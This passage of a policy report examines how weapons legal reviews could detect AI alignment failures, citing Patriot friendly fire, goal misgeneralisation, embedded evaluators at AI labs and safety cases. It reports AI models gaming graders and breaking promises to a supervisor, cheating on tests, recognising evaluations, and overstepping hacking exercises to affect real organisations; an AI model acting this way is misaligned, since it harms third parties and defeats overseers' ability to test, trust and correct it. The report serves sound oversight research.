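This incident combined a false signal with confusing controls and was not an alignment failure. It still shows why interactions are hard to review, since a review usually covers one weapon at a time and crews had invented the standby arrangement only days before. The Army later added a control that requires operators to consent to each engagement, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011).

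Systems can also be dangerous when they exchange too little information. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were a long way from routinely sharing and matching their tracks. Reviewers could learn about such problems from joint exercises, but not from a manufacturer's test report on one battery.

### Why earlier tests did not prevent the shootdowns

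The mistaken shootdowns were very rare as a share of the aircraft Patriot observed, but common as a share of the targets it fired at. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and there were about 60 Patriot units, so the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Two mistaken shootdowns out of millions is a rate of about one in a million or less, and testers would need some three million trials without an error to rule out a rate that low. Yet American Patriot units fired at only eleven targets in the campaign, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. A reviewer who asked how often Patriot misjudged an aircraft it observed would have got a reassuring answer. The share of targets that were friendly was the more useful figure, but it was high partly because Iraq fired few missiles.

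*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the automatic logic could misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and crews' training did not include the warning. Rarity was therefore not the main reason the Army missed the problem. The Defense Science Board was also "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the encrypted identification system, which it said had performed poorly in many exercises.

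The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but according to Hawley it never tested this. Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had weakened during twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The British inquiry said the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says it had less than ten seconds.

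The Army had also changed how it used Patriot. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When it entered service in 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army began relying on it after the Gulf War of 1991, so a reviewer who had approved Patriot under the original guidance would have had good reason to review it again.

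Hawley warned of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has an interest in showing that the Army should have listened. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the largely automatic procedures and wanted operators to have more control.

He reports that when the Army tested new Patriot software around 2006, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. The request to release the software nevertheless stated that all was well and mostly omitted these results. A lawyer who saw only that request would have approved a system whose known faults were recorded in the underlying test data.

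### Goal misgeneralisation

If a system learns its own rules, nobody may notice a fault during testing. The standard demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The researchers trained software agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

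The researchers tested what the agents had learned by letting them pass through the end wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

A test on another 3,000 levels with the coin at the far right would not have revealed any of this. The agent would have collected nearly every coin, and the resulting bound on its error rate would have applied only to levels with the coin in that position.

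More varied training helped the agents do much better on levels with randomly placed coins, even when just 2 per cent of the training levels had them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could find them anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the reward over a fairly large area before agents stopped relying on its usual position. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to seek the coin through further training on the changed levels, without any reward. An army could use that method only if it had data from the new conditions before fighting in them.

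These agents learned by trial and error, but the same thing happens to classifiers that learn from labelled pictures. A system for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. The munition's rule about columns is the same kind of shortcut, so this result applies directly to a small target classifier.

A reviewer could find such a shortcut by asking for tests that separate it from the real target, such as civilian columns and tanks on their own. But it is hard to guess which shortcut to test for. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently because it had learned the colour and not the shape. Testers who had moved the yellow line around to check whether the agent relied on position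 would have found nothing wrong.

### Behaviour aimed at pleasing the grader

Developers train many language models by having an automatic grader score their answers. A model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which looks the same as doing what the developers want until the two differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these two behaviors apart.

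Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task where they could finish the work by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy whose documents said the leaders wanted honesty should keep the promise more often than the other if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows the grader.

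The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. A late version broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively, widening the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests that used harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied by test.

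To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

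This is strong evidence that such training can produce the behaviour, but it does not show how often the o3 that OpenAI released behaves this way, because these versions had no safety training. The results also come mainly from coding, and they would not carry over to a small target classifier, which has no representation of a grader whose approval it could seek. A classifier can still copy the habits of the people who labelled its training pictures, but that is closer to a badly specified objective.

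The finding matters for language models in targeting systems. Suppose a company trains a model to write target files and rewards it whenever an officer approves one. The model might learn to leave out doubts about a target, because doubts lead to rejections. Its score would keep rising on a test that counted approvals, but a test that compared the files with the original intelligence could reveal the omissions.

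Reading the model's written reasoning would help only partly. In the researchers' tests for this behaviour, the two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts but mentioned it in only 30 to 32 per cent, so they took some of those actions without mentioning it. The main method requires retraining copies of the model, which a government usually cannot do if it has bought only a finished product or access to a model.

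A model that recognises when it is under test, and behaves differently then, can defeat ordinary testing however many trials the testers run.

### Changes caused by later fine-tuning

An army that adapts a general language model to its own work will probably fine-tune it, which means briefly training it further on chosen examples. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow field can make it behave badly in unrelated fields, which they call emergent misalignment.

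It is unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both from families of models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length.

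Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can avoid emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the new task before they start to misbehave, and that stopping training early usually prevents the problem while keeping over 90 per cent of the performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Both results could be right, since stopping early sacrifices some performance. An army that keeps training a model to gain the last few per cent may therefore be taking a greater risk of misalignment than it realises.

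If the model masters its task first, a test report on that task would show a success. A reviewer would also need results on many other tasks, from before and after the fine-tuning. A single overall score would not be enough, because inventing facts would matter more in a targeting system than rudeness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen sets of training data across eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

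None of these experiments used military files. An army would not deliberately train a model on bad examples, but its old target files may contain errors, and these papers do not establish whether ordinary errors would have the same effect.

Emergent misalignment does not apply to a small classifier, which has no unrelated skills for retraining to damage. Retraining can still have ordinary side effects, such as the new errors on white ambulances after the munition's winter update, but comparing the two versions would reveal them.

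### Does a reviewer need to know a system's goals?

A military lawyer could object that most of this is irrelevant because a weapon's legality depends on its effects. If software reliably picked lawful targets, it would not matter whether it had learned the concept of a tank or a shortcut that worked equally well.

The objection is right about the law and often right in practice. For a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, a military can keep the conditions of use close to those of the tests, so good test results are good evidence of how the gun will behave in use. The Patriot case also partly supports the objection. Tests and exercises had already produced the wrong effects, so people could see the danger without a theory of the software's goals.

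But "reliably" refers to future effects, and a reviewer has only past results. Before the coin moved, an agent that had learned to run right and one that had learned to seek the coin would have had the same record. To predict what each would do next, a reviewer would have needed to know what it had learned, as well as its scores. What a system has learned is therefore evidence about its future effects. This evidence matters most where an army cannot keep conditions constant, such as on a road that may fill with refugees.

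Reviewers will not always be able to get better knowledge of a system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that even extensive past evidence cannot distinguish a system without design faults from one whose faults cause only very rare failures. A reviewer without that knowledge can still limit approval to the conditions that the tests covered, as long as commanders can tell when they have left those conditions.

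The ratings in this table are judgements about a reviewer who sees only the usual description and test report.

| Failure | Evidence that could reveal it | Likelihood of detection | Relevant to a small target classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly specified objective | The written criteria or training objective; results on friendly and civilian cases that might meet them | Moderate; good if the reviewer reads the criteria | Yes |
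| Goal misgeneralisation | Results on cases that separate the target from likely shortcuts | Low; moderate if the report breaks down errors by type of case | Yes |
| Behaviour aimed at pleasing the grader | Comparison with facts the grader did not score; experiments on retrained copies | Very low | No, though it can copy labellers' habits |
| Different behaviour under test | Records from real use; examination of the model's internal workings | Very low | Unlikely |
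| Changes from later fine-tuning | Results before and after, on tasks beyond the new one | Low for language models; good for a classifier if the update triggers a comparison | Yes, as shifted errors |
| Interaction among systems | Joint exercises with crews, shared interference and failed links | Low, because reviews usually cover one weapon | Yes, once connected to other systems |

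## What would make weapons reviews better at finding alignment failures

Most proposals for improving weapons reviews would give the reviewer more evidence than a description and a test report. AI companies have been trying something similar by letting outside researchers check their safety claims. Like weapons reviewers, these researchers work with a developer that holds nearly all the evidence. Some of their methods would work inside a defence ministry, but others depend on publishing the findings.

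### Records of how developers trained the system

Reviewers do not have to be engineers, but Buchan thinks they must be able to understand both how developers trained a system and how it performed in tests. For the loitering munition in the earlier example, the developers would give them the training objective, an inventory of the training pictures and the saved versions of the software.

The inventory would probably help most. If it sorted the pictures by type of vehicle and formation, a lawyer who knew nothing about neural networks could see that every military vehicle was in a column and find that odd. But someone would have had to record formation, because the pattern would not show up in an inventory that listed only weather and camera angle.

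Reviewers could spot a badly specified goal in the written objective, such as a reward for every target file that an officer approves. The saved versions would show how many attempts the developers made before one passed the test, and what changed when they retrained the system.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access to language models. Earlier that year, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that examining only the finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This argument is weaker for a small target classifier, which can do no harm before the army deploys it.

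These records are cheap to keep if the contract requires them from the start, but expensive to reconstruct years later. The main objection is commercial secrecy. An arms company with one customer will usually accept the customer's terms, and a reviewer with a security clearance can read a trade secret without publishing it. A company that sells a general language model to millions of people has less reason to accept such terms, and may need the army's business less than the army needs its model.

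### What AI companies let outsiders see

Civilian arrangements show what such access might look like. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets evaluators see safety evidence and publish their conclusions because some of that evidence would help malicious people or competitors if it were made public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication.

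OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups. The terms below come from the groups' announcements, press reports and the extracts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal tools and other non-public information, much as an employee could | Anthropic can require redactions |
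| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models and earlier versions of them, training data, behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
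| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests, old transcripts, safety documents | No publishing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She also values interviews with employees because they tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI responded that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects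 to deepen the relationships.

The first results from Anthropic suggest that giving evaluators access to private data is worthwhile. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But after seeing extensive private data, the evaluators thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

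*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last problem is the most serious, but it applies less to weapons reviews. A New Zealand legal director can stop a weapon, and the service that wants it cannot overrule the decision. However, the director probably lacks a small team that knows how to examine a neural network.

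### What would transfer to a classified programme

Evaluators of military AI mostly could not publish their findings as METR does, for the same reasons that governments keep weapons reviews secret. They would therefore lack METR's main power, which is to embarrass a company. Their findings would instead need to bind someone, for example through a rule that no weapon enters service until the approving official has answered them in writing.

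Other terms would be easy to apply to weapons reviews. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A military evaluator could put a similar list in the review file, so that an official who read "no serious errors found" would also learn if, for example, the contractor had withheld the training data. Transluce will also send its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee. A security-cleared parliamentary committee or an inspector general could receive findings and hear disputes for a ministry.

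Security clearances would be an obstacle because they take time and shrink an already small group of specialists. People who have worked for the armed forces or their suppliers may also get clearance more easily, which would again make reviewers less independent.

### Testing by a team the developer does not control

The most direct way to find a learned shortcut is to give an independent team the finished software and let it choose its own test conditions, including ones the developer had not planned for. For the munition, the team might film queues of buses, single tanks, and ambulances in snow.

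In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise it had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the figure does not predict how often customers would see such behaviour.

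A small team can hardly miss something that happens in a fifth of runs. If the true rate had been 1 per cent, the team would have had about a 65 per cent chance of seeing nothing in 43 runs. Independent testers are therefore most useful for finding common failures in conditions that the developer neglected. The exercise also did harm outside the test because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does. A team that tests an armed drone in unfamiliar conditions needs a closed range.

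Testing the right cases can be expensive. To be 95 per cent confident that the munition misjudges fewer than 1 per cent of civilian columns, testers would need to try it on about 300 independent columns and find no mistakes. Archived film of traffic and evacuations would cost less than staging convoys, but it might not match what the munition's camera would record.

The time that testing takes matters even more in wartime, when a unit may want new software within days. An army could prepare by building a library of difficult test cases in peacetime and running each new version through it in a few hours. The developers should not see the library, or they could train the software to pass it. The testers would also have to keep adding cases from the current war. The Pentagon's operational testing office could keep such a library, if it still has the staff after the proposed budget cut.

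No library would help much against a system that recognises tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its evidence that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### A written operating envelope

An operating envelope is a written description of the circumstances in which the evidence supports using a weapon, and a reviewer can make it a condition of approval. A 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC sorted such limits into controls on how forces use the weapon, on its surroundings, and on how people and the machine work together. The Geneva drafts also call for limits on targets, duration and area.

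The envelope for the munition might allow attacks on armoured vehicles within a named area of five kilometres by five, for 30 minutes after launch, in daylight and without snow. Writing down these limits can expose gaps in testing, though not alignment failures themselves, because someone has to compare each planned use with the tests. The comparison can reveal, for example, that nobody has tested the munition on a road full of refugees.

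The envelope makes the weapon less useful to the army, and a commander under pressure may interpret its limits loosely. The envelope also depends on somebody noticing when conditions change, and the officer may not know that a town 10 kilometres away has started to evacuate.

Engineers could add a crude alarm for changes that nobody can see. Suppose the software usually marks about five vehicles an hour on this road as military. If it suddenly marks 180, it could hold its attack until an operator approves it, without having to identify why the number rose. But an enemy armoured brigade would set off the same alarm, so the munition would pause just when the army most wanted it to attack. If the enemy had jammed the radio link, the munition would not attack at all. An army would have to decide in advance whether to accept that risk.

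### Looking inside the network

Interpretability tools examine a network's internal workings to explain its behaviour. They interest reviewers because they might expose a bad rule before it causes an error, even in a system that behaves well in tests.

With a small classifier, a tool might highlight the parts of a picture that raised the score for "military vehicle". If it kept highlighting the vehicles in front and behind, the reviewer would suspect that the software had learned to recognise columns of vehicles. An engineer could then erase those neighbouring vehicles and run the pictures again. If a bus scored 0.95 in a queue and 0.10 alone, that would confirm the suspicion. The decisive evidence comes from an ordinary test, but the tool is valuable because it suggests which shortcut to test for, and guessing the shortcut is the hard part.

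A clean result would be much less useful. The highlighted areas explain one score on one picture, so they do not rule out another shortcut that would matter on a different road. They also do not give the error rate that a lawyer needs.

Language models are harder because a reviewer would be looking for something like an intention to deceive, which doesn't correspond to any obvious part of a picture. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine its controls. Specialists with privileged access are still investigating this, so it is too early to assume an answer. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which is meant to monitor and debug training, is the closest thing to a trial of interpretability in this setting. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

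Reviewers could sensibly use these tools to find problems, but they should not approve a weapon just because the tools found none. Even that limited use requires access to the network's internal numbers, which a company may regard as its most valuable secret.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The main claim in the munition's safety case might be that the munition will rarely attack civilian vehicles on the roads of one region in daylight. Two supporting claims would be that the software misjudges fewer than 1 per cent of each type of civilian vehicle, and that traffic during the war will resemble traffic in the tests. An ordinary test report can leave out the second of these without anyone noticing, but in a safety case a reviewer would see that it had no evidence.

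AI companies have begun to write arguments of this kind about their own models. An early example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company released with an internal review and one by METR. Its August 2026 successor makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. Four further claims support it, including one about experience with earlier models and one about the company's alignment tests.

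METR published its review of that argument on 20 October 2026 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to its models' limited abilities and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

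Jurkovic and colleagues did this work before METR's employee-like access began and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the public evidence would have. A weapons reviewer who gets only a contractor's summary should likewise expect it to make the system look better than the full evidence would.

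The reassuring part of that argument, that a general model is safer if it cannot do much harm, would not work for most weapons. An army buys a munition to find and destroy targets. The munition's safety case would have to depend on what it attacks and on the limits around it, the areas where METR found the evidence about Anthropic's models weakest.

Some flaws in a safety case are easy for a lawyer to find. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. It accepted the report's conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. That evidence included a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR relied instead on other evidence, including its own evaluations. Military reviewers should also distinguish between whether a weapon is safe and whether its maker has shown that it is,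 because a weapon may well be safe without adequate evidence from its maker, and the next version may not be.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, objects to building a system of audits around such documents now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science is too young and that companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather investigators produced new evidence and published as much of it as they can.

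Her objection is convincing for a language model that helps to plan attacks, since nobody has a settled way to measure whether the model would work against its users. It applies less to the munition, because testers can check a claim like "fewer than 1 per cent of buses in a queue". The length of the documents is a problem for both. Anthropic's argument about misalignment is more than 60 pages long, and a legal office with two lawyers might be tempted to approve it because it looks thorough.

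### Logs and near misses

Reviewers can use records from service to find failures that tests missed, including those of a system that behaves differently under test. For each engagement, they would need the image, the place and time, the software's classification and its score. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so it would have to transmit the record first, which jamming could prevent. Records of near misses are just as useful, especially those where an operator called off an attack, because they reveal errors without anyone having died.

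An organization can collect the records of a failure and still overlook it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. It found the batch in August, while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident there. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts then flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely, and the company found nothing else as serious.

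The request from outsiders apparently did more than the company's own first search. An army could get some of this benefit by having someone outside the unit check a random sample of strikes. If 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong kind of vehicle, checkers would find at least one mistake in a sample of 100 about 87 per cent of the time, as long as they could tell from the image what each vehicle was.

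The Senate's draft defence bill would create a repository for failures and near misses, but reviewers would also need a duty to read it and the power to suspend an approval. Soldiers may hesitate to report errors that could end their careers. Protecting soldiers who report honestly from ordinary discipline would help, though no government should extend that protection to war crimes.

### Exchanging methods between states

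France proposed in 2020 that states exchange their review procedures and jointly define best practices. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed a list of good practices at the Geneva talks. Buchan also cites a March 2023 expert meeting, described in a University of Queensland report, where some states were willing to share how they conduct reviews. Vestner and Borgesano suggest adapting the toolkits that lawyers already use for cyber weapons.

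These exchanges would help more if they covered test methods as well as legal procedure. Ten governments could agree, for instance, that every report on a vehicle classifier will include separate error rates for buses, ambulances and civilian columns. Each government would keep its own figures secret. A country that had never thought of testing a classifier on civilian columns would learn to do so from another country.

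Competing companies have done something similar. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, even though these companies have strong reasons to keep secrets from one another. Allies could probably do the same, but rivals are less likely to. If a shared list of tests leaked, an enemy could look for weaknesses it didn't cover.

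### Staff, and the risk of approving too much

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take six people four months. A ministry that assessed three systems a year this thoroughly would need six full-time specialists, and one with thirty systems would need sixty. Few governments could compete with AI companies to hire that many. Ministries would have to reserve the full assessment for systems that plan or summarise, and give small classifiers a shorter check of their training data and their errors by type of vehicle. Officials would then face pressure to describe complicated systems as simple ones.

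More evidence could also make it easier to approve weapons that states ought to prohibit. Campaigners who object to machines killing people without human control would object just as much if the machines were accurate, so test results cannot resolve their objection. A government could still cite a long safety case as proof that it needs no treaty. Reviewers can reduce this risk a little by recording what they could not establish and refusing approval when evidence is missing, but they have no power to decide what the law should be.

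Better evidence can count against a weapon. Norway's careful tests of its own M85 shells helped to get them banned, because campaigners and diplomats could read the results. If a ministry collects equally good evidence about an autonomous weapon and keeps all of it secret, its own officials may make better decisions, but the diplomats negotiating in Geneva will learn nothing from it.
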